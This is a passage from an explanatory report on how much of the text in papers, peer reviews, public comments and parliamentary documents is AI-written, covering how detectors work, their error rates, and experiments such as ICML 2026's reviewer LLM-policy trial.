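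Even taken at face value, these gains are too small to explain the recent totals. If every arXiv author went from not using an LLM to using one, and each gained 36%, submissions would rise by 36%, once. arXiv's monthly total rose by 96% between September 2024 and September 2026, and many authors had already adopted LLMs before then. Either newer models increase output much more than the ones in the study, or many of the additional papers have another cause. The first is quite plausible. Kusumegi and colleagues expected later effects to be much larger than the ones they found, and their data end before reasoning models and research agents, which can do far more of the work than polish an abstract.

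Their second finding is that the link between complex writing and quality was reversed in LLM-assisted papers. They scored each abstract's complexity with a standard formula based on sentence and word length, and took publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference as a sign of merit. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of LLM use, but a lower chance among LLM-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024 showed the same reversal. The signalling theory predicts this pattern, and its appearance in both kinds of data makes it more convincing.

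This result doesn't mean that LLM-assisted papers are bad, or that good writing now indicates bad research. The formula measures long words and sentences, not clarity. Among LLM-assisted papers, a high score may mean the author pasted in the output unchanged, and such an author may also have been careless with the research. Papers posted in early 2024 also had only a few months to get published, although the result held after controlling for month and field.

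### Other reasons for the growth

Machine learning was already attracting money and students before anyone could use an LLM to write a paper, and it attracted more afterwards. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 and found that most trends in scientific writing had continued much as before. The number of papers was a partial exception. It grew faster after 2022 in computer science and physics, which they associate with LLMs, but grew only slightly in mathematics outside Asia. Paper counts in health and life sciences seemed to jump in 2023, but Bekkerman and colleagues think this was mostly a recovery from COVID pandemic disruption.

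The difference between fields fits both explanations. Computer scientists adopted LLMs early, so they should show the largest effect if the tools are responsible, but they also work in the field with the biggest boom. The study ends in 2025, before arXiv's monthly total passed 40,000 and before ICLR submissions more than doubled in a year, so its conclusion about volume may already be out of date.

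LLMs also add to submissions because researchers write papers about them. Felix Navarro and colleagues found that the number of CHI papers presenting a system built on an LLM roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025, and that such systems featured in just over a third of UIST's papers in 2025. These figures cover accepted papers, and the proportion among submissions could be different. Someone who builds an LLM chatbot for nurses and submits a paper about it adds to CHI's total because of LLMs, even if they wrote the paper without one.

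Conference totals also include some papers more than once. ICML 2026 ended with 18,109 rejected or withdrawn submissions, and many authors will have submitted theirs elsewhere. If half had gone to NeurIPS 2026, they would have made up nearly 30% of its submissions. When conferences grow and still accept about a quarter of papers, they reject more papers, and resubmissions of those can raise the next conference's total even if no one writes anything new.

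Political conflict and organised campaigns explain more of the growth in comments on federal dockets than language models do. Most comments from the public have long come through advocacy groups, which recruit supporters much as they would for a petition. The grants rule and a Census Bureau proposal on whom to count in 2030 both passed 100,000 comments in 2026, though earlier versions of these regulations had drawn few. Marcum and Paine point out that both proposals broke sharply with past policy. The grants rule would give political appointees more say over research grants, and the census proposal would leave undocumented immigrants out of the count used to divide seats in Congress. Advocates could have filled both dockets without a language model, and the number of comments doesn't show whether they used one.

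## Estimating how much of the text is AI-written

Some researchers estimate how many papers and comments AI wrote by running each one through an AI-text detector and counting those it labels as AI-written. Others estimate the AI-written share of a whole collection from how often certain words appear in it, without classifying individual documents.

### How detectors and word counts work

The simpler detectors, many of them free, measure how predictable a text is. A language model can estimate the probability of each word from the words before it. LLMs mostly produce probable words, so a text with few surprising words is more likely to have come from one. The commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero are classifiers trained on large numbers of human-written and AI-written texts. *Interpreting Pangram* (Ronacher, 2026) explains that Pangram's developers start with human texts and have an LLM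 write a new text on the same topic or edit part of the original. The classifier learns to tell the versions apart.

Pangram splits a long document into segments, or "windows", and labels each one. It tells users that a ten-page paper that scores 30% probably has about three pages that look like LLM output. The score is not a 30% chance that AI wrote the paper. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) points out that the score is only the detector's own output. Nobody has separately established that AI wrote that share of the text.

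The word-frequency method estimates how much of a collection is AI-written without classifying individual sentences. Suppose "commendable" appears in 1 of every 1,000 human-written sentences and 21 of every 1,000 AI-written ones. If it appears in 3 of every 1,000 sentences in a new collection, AI probably wrote about 10% of the sentences, because 900 human-written sentences would contain the word 0.9 times on average and 100 AI-written ones would contain it 2.1 times.

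The frequency of a single word is a poor guide to AI use, since it can change for other reasons. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, therefore used all adjectives except technical terms. They counted how often each appeared in ICLR reviews from 2018 to 2022, before ChatGPT, and in reviews that an LLM wrote from papers and the conference's instructions. These counts give the probability of the adjectives in a sentence x in human reviews, P(x), and in AI reviews, Q(x). If AI produced a share α of the sentences in a new collection, the probability for each sentence is (1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x). The estimate is the value of α that makes the whole collection most probable.

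Liang and colleagues tested the method on mixtures of human and AI reviews in known proportions, and its estimates were off by less than 2.4 percentage points. They then applied it to reviews from the first conferences after ChatGPT's release. The estimates were 6.5% of the review text at CoRL, a robotics conference, 9.1% at NeurIPS 2023, 10.6% at ICLR 2024 and 16.9% at EMNLP, a language processing conference. Reviews for the Nature group of journals showed no significant increase.

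These percentages are shares of sentences that an LLM wrote or substantially modified, not shares of reviews that reviewers delegated to an LLM. The estimate barely rose when ChatGPT corrected the grammar of old reviews, but when it expanded reviewers' outlines into full prose, the estimate rose by about the share of reviews expanded. Liang and colleagues doubted that many reviewers were having ChatGPT write whole reviews, and thought that expanded notes could account for much of what they found.

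Word counts become outdated, however. "Meticulous" was about 35 times as common in ICLR's 2024 reviews as before, but a later model may overuse different words, and human reviewers' vocabulary also changes with the topics in fashion. Anyone who repeats the study needs new samples from the models people are using.

### The reviews of ICLR 2026

In November 2025 Graham Neubig, an AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, received reviews from ICLR that he suspected were AI-generated. They were "very verbose with lots of bullet points" and asked for unusual analyses. He offered a reward to anyone who could scan the whole conference for AI-written text, and Pangram's chief executive replied the next day. The company screened 19,490 papers and 75,800 reviews, according to a Nature article excerpted by Pam (2025) in *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI*.

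Pangram's detector labelled 21% of ICLR reviews (15,899) as fully AI-generated and found some sign of AI in more than half. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, reports much less AI text in the papers, with about 61% mostly human-written and 9% containing AI text in more than half of their segments. TechStory reports that the detector judged 199 papers, about 1%, to be entirely AI-written. The scan did not include some other such papers because the organisers had already rejected them.

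Pangram sells the detector, and Emi ends the article by urging conferences and publishers to adopt AI detection. The company therefore had an interest in finding a large problem, though it published its results for individual reviews and papers. It also ran the detector on ICLR reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT. The detector labeled about 1 in 1,000 as lightly AI-edited, 1 in 10,000 as heavily AI-edited, and none as fully AI-generated.

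Liang and colleagues counted 13,161 reviews at ICLR 2022. Even with no errors among that many reviews, the detector's true error rate could be as high as about 1 in 4,400. At that rate, it would have mislabelled fewer than 20 of the 2026 reviews. The real rate could be somewhat higher if Pangram had trained its detector on some of the 2022 reviews, but it would have to be hundreds of times higher to matter much to the total. Fully human-written reviews therefore account for very little of the 21%.

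A more serious limitation is that the check on old reviews can't show how the detector handles reviews that a person drafted and ChatGPT polished, because no reviewer could use ChatGPT this way in 2022. ICLR's rules allowed such reviews in 2026.

### Human reviews that AI has polished

In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors on peer reviews. They started with 3,499 reviews that were certain to be human work because they dated from 2017 or earlier. LLMs then reviewed the same papers from scratch, expanded the key points of a human review into a new one, or polished a human review for grammar and flow. With some further variants, this produced a dataset of 50,156 reviews.

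On the simple cases, Pangram caught 98.3% of the reviews that an LLM had written from scratch, and GPTZero caught 95.8%. Pangram flagged none of the purely human reviews, and GPTZero flagged 1%. In the harder part of the test, which used newer LLMs and more varied prompts, Pangram labelled 3.1% of the human reviews that an LLM had polished as "AI", and GPTZero labelled 3.4%. Both companies also offer a "mixed" label, which would have been easier to defend. Saha and colleagues read these cases and confirmed that the LLM had added no new technical content.

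Fast-DetectGPT, the best of the three open-source detectors, was worse in both respects. It detected only about 70% of the reviews written from scratch and wrongly flagged 4.6% of the polished ones.

The error rate also depended on which LLM polished the review. Pangram's was 0.5% with GPT-5 and 5.5% with a Qwen model. If the reviewer attached the paper, or did not tell the LLM to leave the content alone, the LLM sometimes added its own criticisms, and Pangram labelled around 20% of such reviews "AI". A reviewer who did this would have broken the rules unintentionally.

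Saha and colleagues think the 21% figure for ICLR is probably too high, but careful polishing can't explain most of it. If people had written all 75,800 reviews and had an LLM polish them carefully, an error rate of 3.1% would have produced about 2,350 flags. Pangram reported nearly seven times as many. Reviews that an LLM expanded from a reviewer's own notes could explain many more, because Pangram labelled 92.6% of those "AI". Pangram's figure is therefore a fairly good estimate of how many reviews an LLM worded, but it is much less reliable as an estimate of how many reviewers had no opinion of their own.

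Emi argues that reviewers delegated their judgement, because reviews with more AI text gave higher scores, and polishing alone should not change a score. But reviewers who like a paper may have less to say about it and be more willing to let an LLM write the rest. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* also notes that earlier analyses found AI-written reviews to be harsher than human ones.

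Detectors had the same difficulty with polished text in other tests. *SnapJudge* (2026) describes a newer detector that made no mistakes on Saha and colleagues' human reviews but often labelled the polished ones "AI". In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of human-written abstracts after light AI editing, and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. Those rates aren't directly comparable with the 3%, since they come from a cutoff on the detector's score rather than its "AI" label.

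Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) treats any human text that has passed through an LLM as AI prose, even though the lightest edits in one of its test sets changed only about 2% of the words. Pangram labels text as AI-assisted only above a certain amount of editing. Until a venue decides how much AI editing it allows, it can't tell whether a detector was wrong to flag a review that was polished with an LLM.

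### Federal comments and Internet-Drafts

Scans of other collections have found much less AI text. The Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, used Pangram to check all 144 comments from two FCC proceedings, one about moving telephone networks to internet technology and the other about satellite licensing. *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)*, the institute's article on the results, reports that Pangram classified 131 comments as fully human-written, 11 as containing some AI text and only 2 as fully AI-generated. The article discloses that an LLM wrote it.

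Companies, trade groups and advocacy organisations filed most of these comments, so the result is weak evidence about dockets that attract mass campaigns, where anyone trying to simulate public support would use AI. It is better evidence about the detailed comments that take officials longest to answer. At least in these two proceedings, professional commenters had not used LLMs for much of their writing.

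Pangram split a filing by Embratel, a satellite operator, into 17 windows. The first seven, which included the company's background and its arguments on foreign ownership and surety bonds, scored 4% or less. Most of the later windows scored above 50%, and a numbered list of proposals on reporting satellite positions reached 79%. In its article, the Institute suggests that lawyers wrote the core of the filing and used AI for the routine parts. That is plausible, but Pangram advises against scanning lists and formulaic text, so the format may have raised some of the scores.

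Jaime Jiménez, the working group chair who spoke after Nottingham in Vienna, looked for AI style in 1,473 Internet-Drafts from January to April 2026. *Measuring AI authorship of IETF drafts* (Jiménez, 2026) describes a two-stage method. Software takes an excerpt of a few thousand words or word fragments from each draft and calculates statistics such as average word length and the density of stock phrases. Four LLMs then receive the excerpt and the statistics, and rate the prose from 0 to 10 on uniformity, hedging, specificity, depth and originality. Their combined verdict includes an AI percentage. Jiménez told the models to lean towards "probably human".

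Jiménez found a limited amount of machine-like style. It did not seem to be growing, but he said it was too early to be sure, since four months is a short time in which to see a trend. The result doesn't mean that few authors used AI. He thought AI drafting was becoming more common but that people probably edited the text before submitting it, and his method would miss much of their AI use.

The scores depend much more on a draft's subject than on whether an LLM wrote it. The median score was 56% in a group called dmsc and 38% in one on network management, but 14% in a group on secure messaging and 12% in one on a compact data format. The high-scoring groups write about frameworks and architectures, which takes long, abstract words whether the writer is a person or an LLM, and average word length is one of the method's two strongest signals. A draft that specifies the meaning of each byte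 in a message has to be concrete, so it gets a low score even if an LLM wrote it.

Non-native English raises the scores for a related reason. People writing in a second language often rely on common words and familiar sentence patterns, which makes their prose more predictable. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) cites earlier findings that non-native writing, like LLM output, is often predictable and has little variation. Turnitin, a company that sells plagiarism and AI detection, reported a significant difference in false positives between native and non-native writers only for texts under 300 words. Jiménez's excerpts are longer, but he warns that non-native prose triggers his tool whether or not the writer used AI. Non-native writers also have more reason to use an LLM, as Feng does, so some of their high scores may be correct.

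Comparing each group with its own drafts from before ChatGPT would be more informative, but the slides don't include that baseline. If the data-format group had scored 5% in 2021, its 12% would be more interesting than the 38% for network management. The overall result, like the IETF's totals, is compatible with Snijders's complaint about some working groups.

### British and Swedish parliamentary texts

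Parliaments publish large numbers of similar documents every year, which makes a before-and-after comparison easier. In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) studied 4,209 written statements from the British parliament and 13,565 motions from the Swedish one, dating from 2021 to April 2026. They trained a separate classifier for each language on older texts and on LLM versions of them. Each classifier gives every word and word pair a positive or negative weight and adds up the weights, so a reader can see why it flagged a text. For example, "United Kingdom" counts as evidence of AI and "UK" as evidence of a human author.

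| Texts that the classifier flagged | Before ChatGPT | Latest period |
|---|---|---|
| British statements, judged as a whole | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| Swedish motions, judged as a whole | 0.03% | 6.5% |
| British statements with at least one flagged paragraph | 2.4% | 15.5% |
| Swedish motions with at least one flagged paragraph | 1.0% | 9.4% |

The figures from before ChatGPT show how often the classifier flags text when almost none of it is AI-written. Correcting for this baseline reduces the latest paragraph-level results to about 13% in Britain and 8.5% in Sweden. The baseline may not be constant, though. The share of British paragraphs flagged rose from 2.4% in 2021 to 3.5% in 2022, even though ChatGPT was available for only the last month of 2022.

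The Swedish increase is more convincing than the British one because it continued over several sessions and involves many more documents. If statements arrived at a steady rate, the British figure of 2.1% for the first four months of 2026 represents only about six texts. Suvanto and colleagues also searched the texts for words such as "ChatGPT" and "Copilot" and found no disclosure of LLM use. Insiders wrote these texts, not members of the public, but they show that official writing can change without anyone declaring it.

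### How often a flag is wrong

Suppose an agency receives 20,000 comments, of which AI wrote 1,000. Its detector catches 90% of those and has a false positive rate of 1%, meaning that it flags 1 in 100 of the comments that people wrote. It will correctly flag 900 AI-written comments and mistakenly flag 190 of the 19,000 human ones, so about 17% of its 1,090 flags will be wrong. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would mistakenly flag only 19 human comments, or about 2% of all its flags.

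The share of wrong flags also depends on how much AI text there is to find:

| AI-written comments among 20,000 | Correct flags | Wrong flags at a 1% rate | Wrong flags at a 0.1% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 180 | 198 (52% of all flags) | 20 (10%) |
| 1,000 | 900 | 190 (17%) | 19 (2%) |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 100 (1%) | 10 (0.1%) |

A detector's flags are least trustworthy where AI text is rare. AI text is rare in the FCC proceedings, so a flag there would need more checking than a flag from the same detector on an ICLR review.

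The best detectors now seem to have false positive rates well below 0.1% on ordinary human prose. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) independently tested four detectors and found error rates near zero for Pangram, the only one that could keep false positives to 0.5% or less without missing much AI text. Ronacher quotes Pangram's own, more recent figure of 0.0041%. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran a later version of Pangram on 20,100 web pages from before LLMs were in common use, and Pangram flagged 2 of them.

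Ruby (2026), in *I spent $715 trying to claim the Pangram bounty*, looked for human-written text that Pangram would flag as AI-written. Ruby is a moderator of LessWrong, a discussion forum that uses Pangram to screen new users' posts, and chose 1,226 passages from before 2020 that Pangram seemed likely to misclassify. It flagged none of them. By the statistical rule of three, this puts the false positive rate for such passages below roughly 1 in 400, with 95% confidence.

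The AI-written share of public comments may be harder to estimate because form letters are often both very short and template-based, and Pangram advises against scanning either kind of text. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) collected comments on federal AI policy and found that the form comments it excluded had a median length of 113 words. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) found that a single cutoff gave very different false positive rates for different kinds of short text, and it recommends against making decisions about a person from a short-text detector alone.

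In July 2026, a reader accused the writer Freddie deBoer of using AI because Pangram had labelled a passage of about 300 words as 100% AI-written with high confidence. When deBoer submitted the whole 5,000-word essay, Pangram labelled all of it human (deBoer 2026, *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*). One case can't show how common this is, especially since people are more likely to write about a detector's errors than its correct results. Ruby's passages had a median length of 320 words and produced no errors, and Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram's accuracy largely held up even below 50 words. But the case does show that Pangram's stated confidence is not a reliable guide to whether a particular flag is right.

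Polishing affects the detector's error rate more than length does. If all 19,000 human commenters in the example had an LLM tidy up their drafts, and the detector wrongly flagged 3.1% of them, those 589 people would make up four in ten of everyone it flagged. Translation may be another source of error. According to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts*, Pangram's documentation says the detector isn't meant for AI translations, which some commenters will need to take part at all.

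Detectors miss some AI text too, and people can evade them. Researchers can measure false positives on old documents, but they rarely know which recent ones AI wrote, so they can't measure how many the detector missed. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) notes this limit in its own data. It also found that Pangram and GPTZero had very low false positive rates on old essays when only the label "AI" counted as a positive, but much higher rates when "mixed" also counted. A venue that wants to catch every use of AI therefore has to accept more false accusations.

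### Estimates for a collection and sanctions on a person

The agency in the example can correct its total without finding the 190 mistakes. Its detector flagged 1,090 of 20,000 comments, or 5.45%. To estimate the true share, it subtracts the false positive rate from the share flagged, then divides by the difference between the detection rate and the false positive rate:

(5.45% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%) = 5%

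This estimate is correct, because AI wrote 1,000 of the 20,000 comments. But the calculation doesn't help the 190 people whose comments the detector wrongly flagged, because it can't identify them.

The correction is only as accurate as the error rates used in it. If the true false positive rate were 2%, the detector would flag 1,280 comments, and an agency that still assumed 1% would estimate the AI share at about 6%. That error is tolerable if the agency wants to know whether AI-written comments are rare or a large part of its docket. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* measures its detector's false positives on pages from before LLMs, and an agency could do the same with its old dockets. The agency would still have to guess the error rate for AI-polished comments, because the old dockets don't contain any.

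Comparisons within a collection are often more reliable than estimates of the total AI share, since many errors affect both groups equally. Liang and colleagues found a larger AI share in reviews submitted within three days of the deadline and in reviews by people who reported low confidence. In 2026, Pangram flagged 74% of sampled posts by new LessWrong users and 6% of those by established users, compared with 16% and 3% in 2024. Each sample had only 80 posts, and new users may polish or translate their posts more often, but false positives alone could not plausibly produce a difference that large.

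Sanctions need much better evidence. Saha and colleagues calculate that at a conference the size of NeurIPS 2025, which had more than 75,000 reviews, a false positive rate of 0.1% could lead to 75 wrongful accusations of misconduct, and a rate of 3% to 2,250. They conclude that a conference can't enforce a rule that allows polishing with AI but forbids AI-written reviews. A complete ban on LLMs would be easier to enforce fairly with a detector, because a flag on a polished review would then be correct. But the detector would miss most people who only polish, since Pangram labelled about three quarters of the polished reviews "human".

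Long documents give somewhat better grounds for action. In 2026 the position paper track at NeurIPS rejected 178 submissions, or 18.4%, because Pangram had flagged a large share of their text. If each window of a polished paper had an independent 3% chance of being wrongly flagged, a paper with ten windows would have about a five-in-a-million chance of five or more wrong flags. But the errors may not be independent, because an author whose style looks like an LLM's in one paragraph may well write the same way in the next. Saha and colleagues' reviews were too short to test this. The organisers also checked submission patterns and authors' statements about AI use, which don't depend on style.

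ICLR's organisers said they would treat detector results only as a reason for people to look more closely. Those people may find an invented reference or a criticism of a figure that isn't in the paper. The author or reviewer is responsible for such errors, whatever software they used. Commenters on a public docket are allowed to use AI, so a correct flag doesn't prove wrongdoing there.

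## Experiments with reviewers, officials and readers

Detectors can estimate how much of a collection was written by AI, but they can't show whether AI text changes what readers do. To test this, researchers have sent AI-written text to real institutions and varied what reviewers were allowed to do with LLMs. Two of these experiments predate ChatGPT.

### A Medicaid docket and letters to legislators

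*Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* describes how Weiss filed 1,001 computer-generated comments with a federal agency in October 2019. The comments were about Idaho's plan to add work-reporting requirements to Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Weiss took comments about similar plans in 17 other states, changed the names of places and governors to Idaho's, and trained the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on them. The model produced 179,034 comments. Weiss read 2,082 of them and kept the 1,001 that were most coherent and relevant.

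A script on an old laptop filed the bot's comments over four days. The website accepted 897 of them from one internet address before it began blocking the script, which then sent the rest through addresses in Seattle and Frankfurt. The bot filed 55% of the 1,810 comments in the docket. Weiss told the agency about the bot's comments on the first working day after the comment period closed and withdrew them all.

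Weiss also paid online workers to judge whether a bot or a human had written a comment. Of 198 people, 108 passed a test with six easy examples. Those 108 each judged 20 comments, drawn from 50 by the bot and 50 by other commenters, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. They were right 49.6% of the time. They called 69% of the bot's comments human and 67% of the other comments human, so who wrote a comment hardly affected their answers. Some real comments looked suspicious because the sender had left in the words "Insert Comment Here", probably from an advocacy group's form.

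The workers spent an average of 13.5 seconds on each comment. An official who knew the subject and read more slowly might have done better, for example by noticing the contradiction in a comment about a daughter who "was laid off from her job one week after her termination". But careful reading would not have shown that another commenter, a supposed social worker with over 35 years' experience, didn't exist.

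In a 2020 field experiment, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 US state legislators and compared how often their offices replied to human-written and AI-written messages. They assumed that a busy office would not answer an obviously robotic message. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, and GPT-3 wrote new letters modelled on them. Kreps and Kriner describe the experiment in *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, published by Brookings.

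Overall, the reply rates differed by only 2%. They were almost identical for letters on gun control and health policy. On education, the AI-written letters got more replies, though the difference could have been due to chance. Legislators replied 4% less often to AI-written letters on policing, reproductive rights and taxes. Some offices noticed mistakes, such as a letter in which "Rebecca Johnson" introduced herself as a single father.

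A reply doesn't prove that anyone believed the letter, since an office may send everyone the same answer. The human letters came from students imitating constituents. The experiment shows that GPT-3 could imitate those students, but it can't show how either kind of letter compares with one from a voter who cares about a bill. It suggests that AI-written letters can take up nearly as much of an office's time as human ones.

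### What later models change

In 2019, Weiss's readers were already only guessing which comments were AI-generated, so better models could not make short comments much harder to recognise. Newer models have mainly removed the manual work. Weiss had to reject about half of the comments, and kept them to 75–100 words because longer ones gave the model more chances to make a revealing mistake. Kreps and Kriner thought a person would have to check letters to avoid such mistakes, which would limit how far a campaign could automate them. By late 2026, models seldom needed that check. They could also add local details, and Kreps and Kriner had told legislative staff to treat a lack of such details as a warning sign.

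Readers don't seem to have become much better at recognising AI text. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026. Of 24 results on text, only two were clearly above chance. Accuracy averaged 58% for documents that readers use to judge an author's competence, such as application statements, manuscripts and essays. In several of these studies, readers also thought the AI-written documents were better.

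The review probably somewhat understates how well readers can identify AI-written text. Ramos calculated margins of error from the number of readers, and several studies had fewer than ten, so they could hardly have produced a clear result. For example, two people who assessed applicants to a physical therapy programme identified AI-written statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, but the review doesn't count even this as clearly above chance.

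It may also matter whether readers are looking for AI. In one small study that Ramos includes, people who knew that their chat partner might be a chatbot were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had no warning. But if suspicion leads legislators to discount all letters, real constituents will lose influence, even in places where nobody has sent a fake one. In *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication*, Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich (2025) set out to study how generative AI affects political attitudes and behaviour beyond the persuasive effect of the messages themselves, including through people's awareness that AI may have drafted them.

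### Two policies at ICML 2026

The largest experiment on AI use in these venues took place at ICML 2026. Kim and colleagues worked with the organisers to test whether reviews and decisions change when reviewers are allowed to use an LLM. In 2025, the conference had banned reviewers from using LLMs. For 2026, it wrote two policies for its main track and assigned each reviewer to one.

The conservative policy states that "use of LLMs in any stage of reviewing is strictly prohibited". It makes an exception for inadvertent use through tools that people don't traditionally think of as LLMs, such as web search and grammar checkers.

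The permissive policy allowed reviewers to use an LLM to understand the paper and related work, and to polish their reviews. They could give it the paper if the service didn't train on their data and limited how long it kept that data. They could not delegate "judgement and critique of the paper", so they couldn't ask an LLM to assess the paper's quality, identify its strengths and weaknesses, suggest points or questions for the authors, outline the review or write it. Under both policies, reviewers had to read the whole main body of the paper and take responsibility for everything in their review.

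Authors could insist on the conservative policy or accept either one. They insisted on it for 7,041 of the 23,918 main-track papers (29.4%) and accepted either for the other 16,877 (70.6%). Authors had no option to ask for the permissive policy, so accepting either one doesn't mean they wanted reviewers to use AI. Insisting on the ban also had a drawback, since any of the paper's authors who were reviewers had to be willing to work under it.

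Of the 16,824 reviewers the organisers asked, 16.2% preferred the conservative policy, which banned LLM use, 33.9% preferred the permissive one, which allowed it, and 49.9% were happy with either.

### What Kim and colleagues randomised

Kim and colleagues randomised twice, without overriding anyone's stated preference. In the first randomisation, they took the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy and moved a random 10% (1,686) to the conservative policy. Only reviewers working under the ban could review these papers. The other 15,191 stayed under the permissive policy but could have reviewers working under either policy.

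The second randomisation covered reviewers who were happy with either policy and whose assigned papers all allowed the permissive one. Kim and colleagues assigned 1,008 of them to the ban and 912 to the permissive policy. For each of the 940 papers with at least one reviewer from each group, they compared the two groups' reviews.

The table's last column gives the average difference between reviews of the same paper (permissive minus conservative), with its 95% confidence interval. Area chairs rated the quality of the reviews, and Kim and colleagues rescaled the ratings to adjust for how strict each chair was.

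| Outcome | Papers under the conservative policy | Papers under the permissive policy | Difference between reviewers of the same paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% | – |
| Score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 | 0.002 (−0.067 to 0.071) |
| Reviewer's confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 | 0.004 (−0.064 to 0.072) |
| Length in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 | 199 (44 to 354) |
| Quality rating (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 | −0.007 (−0.112 to 0.097) |

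The policy had almost no effect on acceptance, scores or confidence. With this many papers, a difference in acceptance of more than about three percentage points is unlikely. But the acceptance rate would also have stayed the same if one policy had led reviewers to accept more weak papers and reject as many more good ones. The trial is therefore good evidence that allowing some LLM use didn't make reviewers more lenient or harsher overall, but much weaker evidence that it didn't change the accuracy of their decisions.

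Reviews were longer under the permissive policy in both comparisons. Between the two groups of papers, the difference was 250 characters (interval 204 to 296), or about 7%. That is roughly a sentence or two, and about a quarter of the standard deviation across papers.

The result for quality is less clear. Area chairs rated reviews of papers under the permissive policy 0.08 points higher (interval 0.05 to 0.12), or 0.15 standard deviations. There was no such difference between the randomised reviewers, although the interval is wide enough to include 0.08. The results may differ because the two groups of papers had partly different reviewers. Only papers that weren't moved to the ban could go to reviewers who had asked for and received the permissive policy. The comparison between papers may therefore reflect who wrote the reviews as well as the rules they followed.

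Area chairs may also prefer longer reviews. Reviews 1,000 characters longer had ratings about 0.20 points higher, and adjusting for length cut the difference between the policies from 0.08 to 0.04. In an earlier experiment at NeurIPS 2022, which Kim and colleagues cite, people gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had padded without adding useful information. LLMs can easily make text longer, so a venue that rewards reviewers based on such ratings could reward padding.

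### The effect of a policy and the effect of AI

The trial compares reviewers who were given different rules on AI use, and many didn't follow them. Kim and colleagues ran Pangram on 500 reviews from each randomised group, and it classified 48.2% as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under the permissive policy. The ban therefore changed the result for only about 13 reviews in every 100. The groups were alike on this measure for the other 87, where reviewers used AI in both groups or in neither.

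This makes it hard for the trial to detect even a fairly large effect of AI use. If using an LLM added half a point to a reviewer's score, and the permissive policy raised the share of reviewers using one by 13 percentage points, the average score would rise by only about 0.065, which is within the margin of error for the randomised reviewers. The comparison between papers would probably have revealed a half-point effect, because it includes far more papers and the difference in Pangram's results was about 22 percentage points. But the problem with that comparison is that the reviewers differed too.

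Comparing reviewers who used an LLM with those who didn't would be worse, because people who turn to an LLM may be busier, less experienced or less familiar with the topic, and any of these could affect the review. Random assignment removes such differences only if Kim and colleagues compare everyone in one group with everyone in the other, including those who ignored the rules. That comparison gives a fair estimate of the effect of a conference announcing one policy instead of the other, at least among reviewers like these. This is useful to organisers because they can choose a policy but can't directly choose what reviewers do.

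ICML gave area chairs no specific guidance on LLMs. In a survey after the conference, 75 of 160 area chairs said they had used an LLM for their duties. Of the 72 who described how, nearly half had used it to combine the views of different reviewers. Area chairs therefore probably used LLMs to help make some decisions on papers under the ban.

NeurIPS 2026 has tried a design that comes closer to testing AI use itself. Kim and colleagues report that reviewers volunteered for the experiment and were then assigned to work without an LLM, with open-ended LLM help or with structured LLM help. Volunteers may be more likely to do what they agreed to, but they will be less typical of reviewers.

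### What ICML's reviewers said they did

The anonymous survey ran from 5 to 19 July 2026 and received 1,486 valid responses, 1,311 of them from reviewers. Of those who said they had worked under the ban, 22.5% (165 of 732) admitted to using an LLM. Under the permissive policy, 91.5% had used one, and 36.5% (155 of 425) reported at least one use that the policy explicitly prohibited.

The most common prohibited use was brainstorming feedback, questions or edge cases, which 24.2% of reviewers under the permissive policy reported. An LLM had drafted an outline or part of the review for 16.2%, and 14.8% had used one to identify a paper's strengths or weaknesses (some did more than one of these). The policy didn't mention some other popular uses, such as checking technical correctness (40.7%) and expanding notes into full text (22.8%). A reviewer who asks an LLM whether a proof is correct may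 well get an answer that criticizes the paper, so even well-intentioned reviewers would find it hard to follow this rule exactly.

Reviewers who admitted to inappropriate or borderline LLM use often blamed their workload, a lack of time or uncertainty about the rules. One said they may sometimes have been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment". Two months after the review period, almost one in ten reviewers said they didn't know which policy they had worked under.

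These percentages come from the roughly 7% of ICML's reviewers who chose to answer. The survey also excluded reviewers the organisers had caught and sanctioned for breaking the ban. Others may have worried about admitting misconduct even anonymously, which would make the true rate of rule-breaking higher. People with strong feelings about the policy may also have been more likely to respond. Reviewers who won the conference's Gold award made up 41% of respondents but 25% of all reviewers. Kim and colleagues adjusted for this and got similar rates of 23.3% and 35.9%, but the adjustment doesn't account for differences between the winners who answered and those who didn't.

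Pangram's results suggest much more LLM use under the ban than the survey does. Even among reviewers who had asked for the conservative policy, Pangram classified about 41% of reviews as AI-generated or mixed. Some of the flagged reviewers may have broken a rule they had chosen, while others may have used a permitted grammar checker or had their reviews wrongly labelled "mixed". The true rate of rule-breaking probably lies between the survey's figure and Pangram's.

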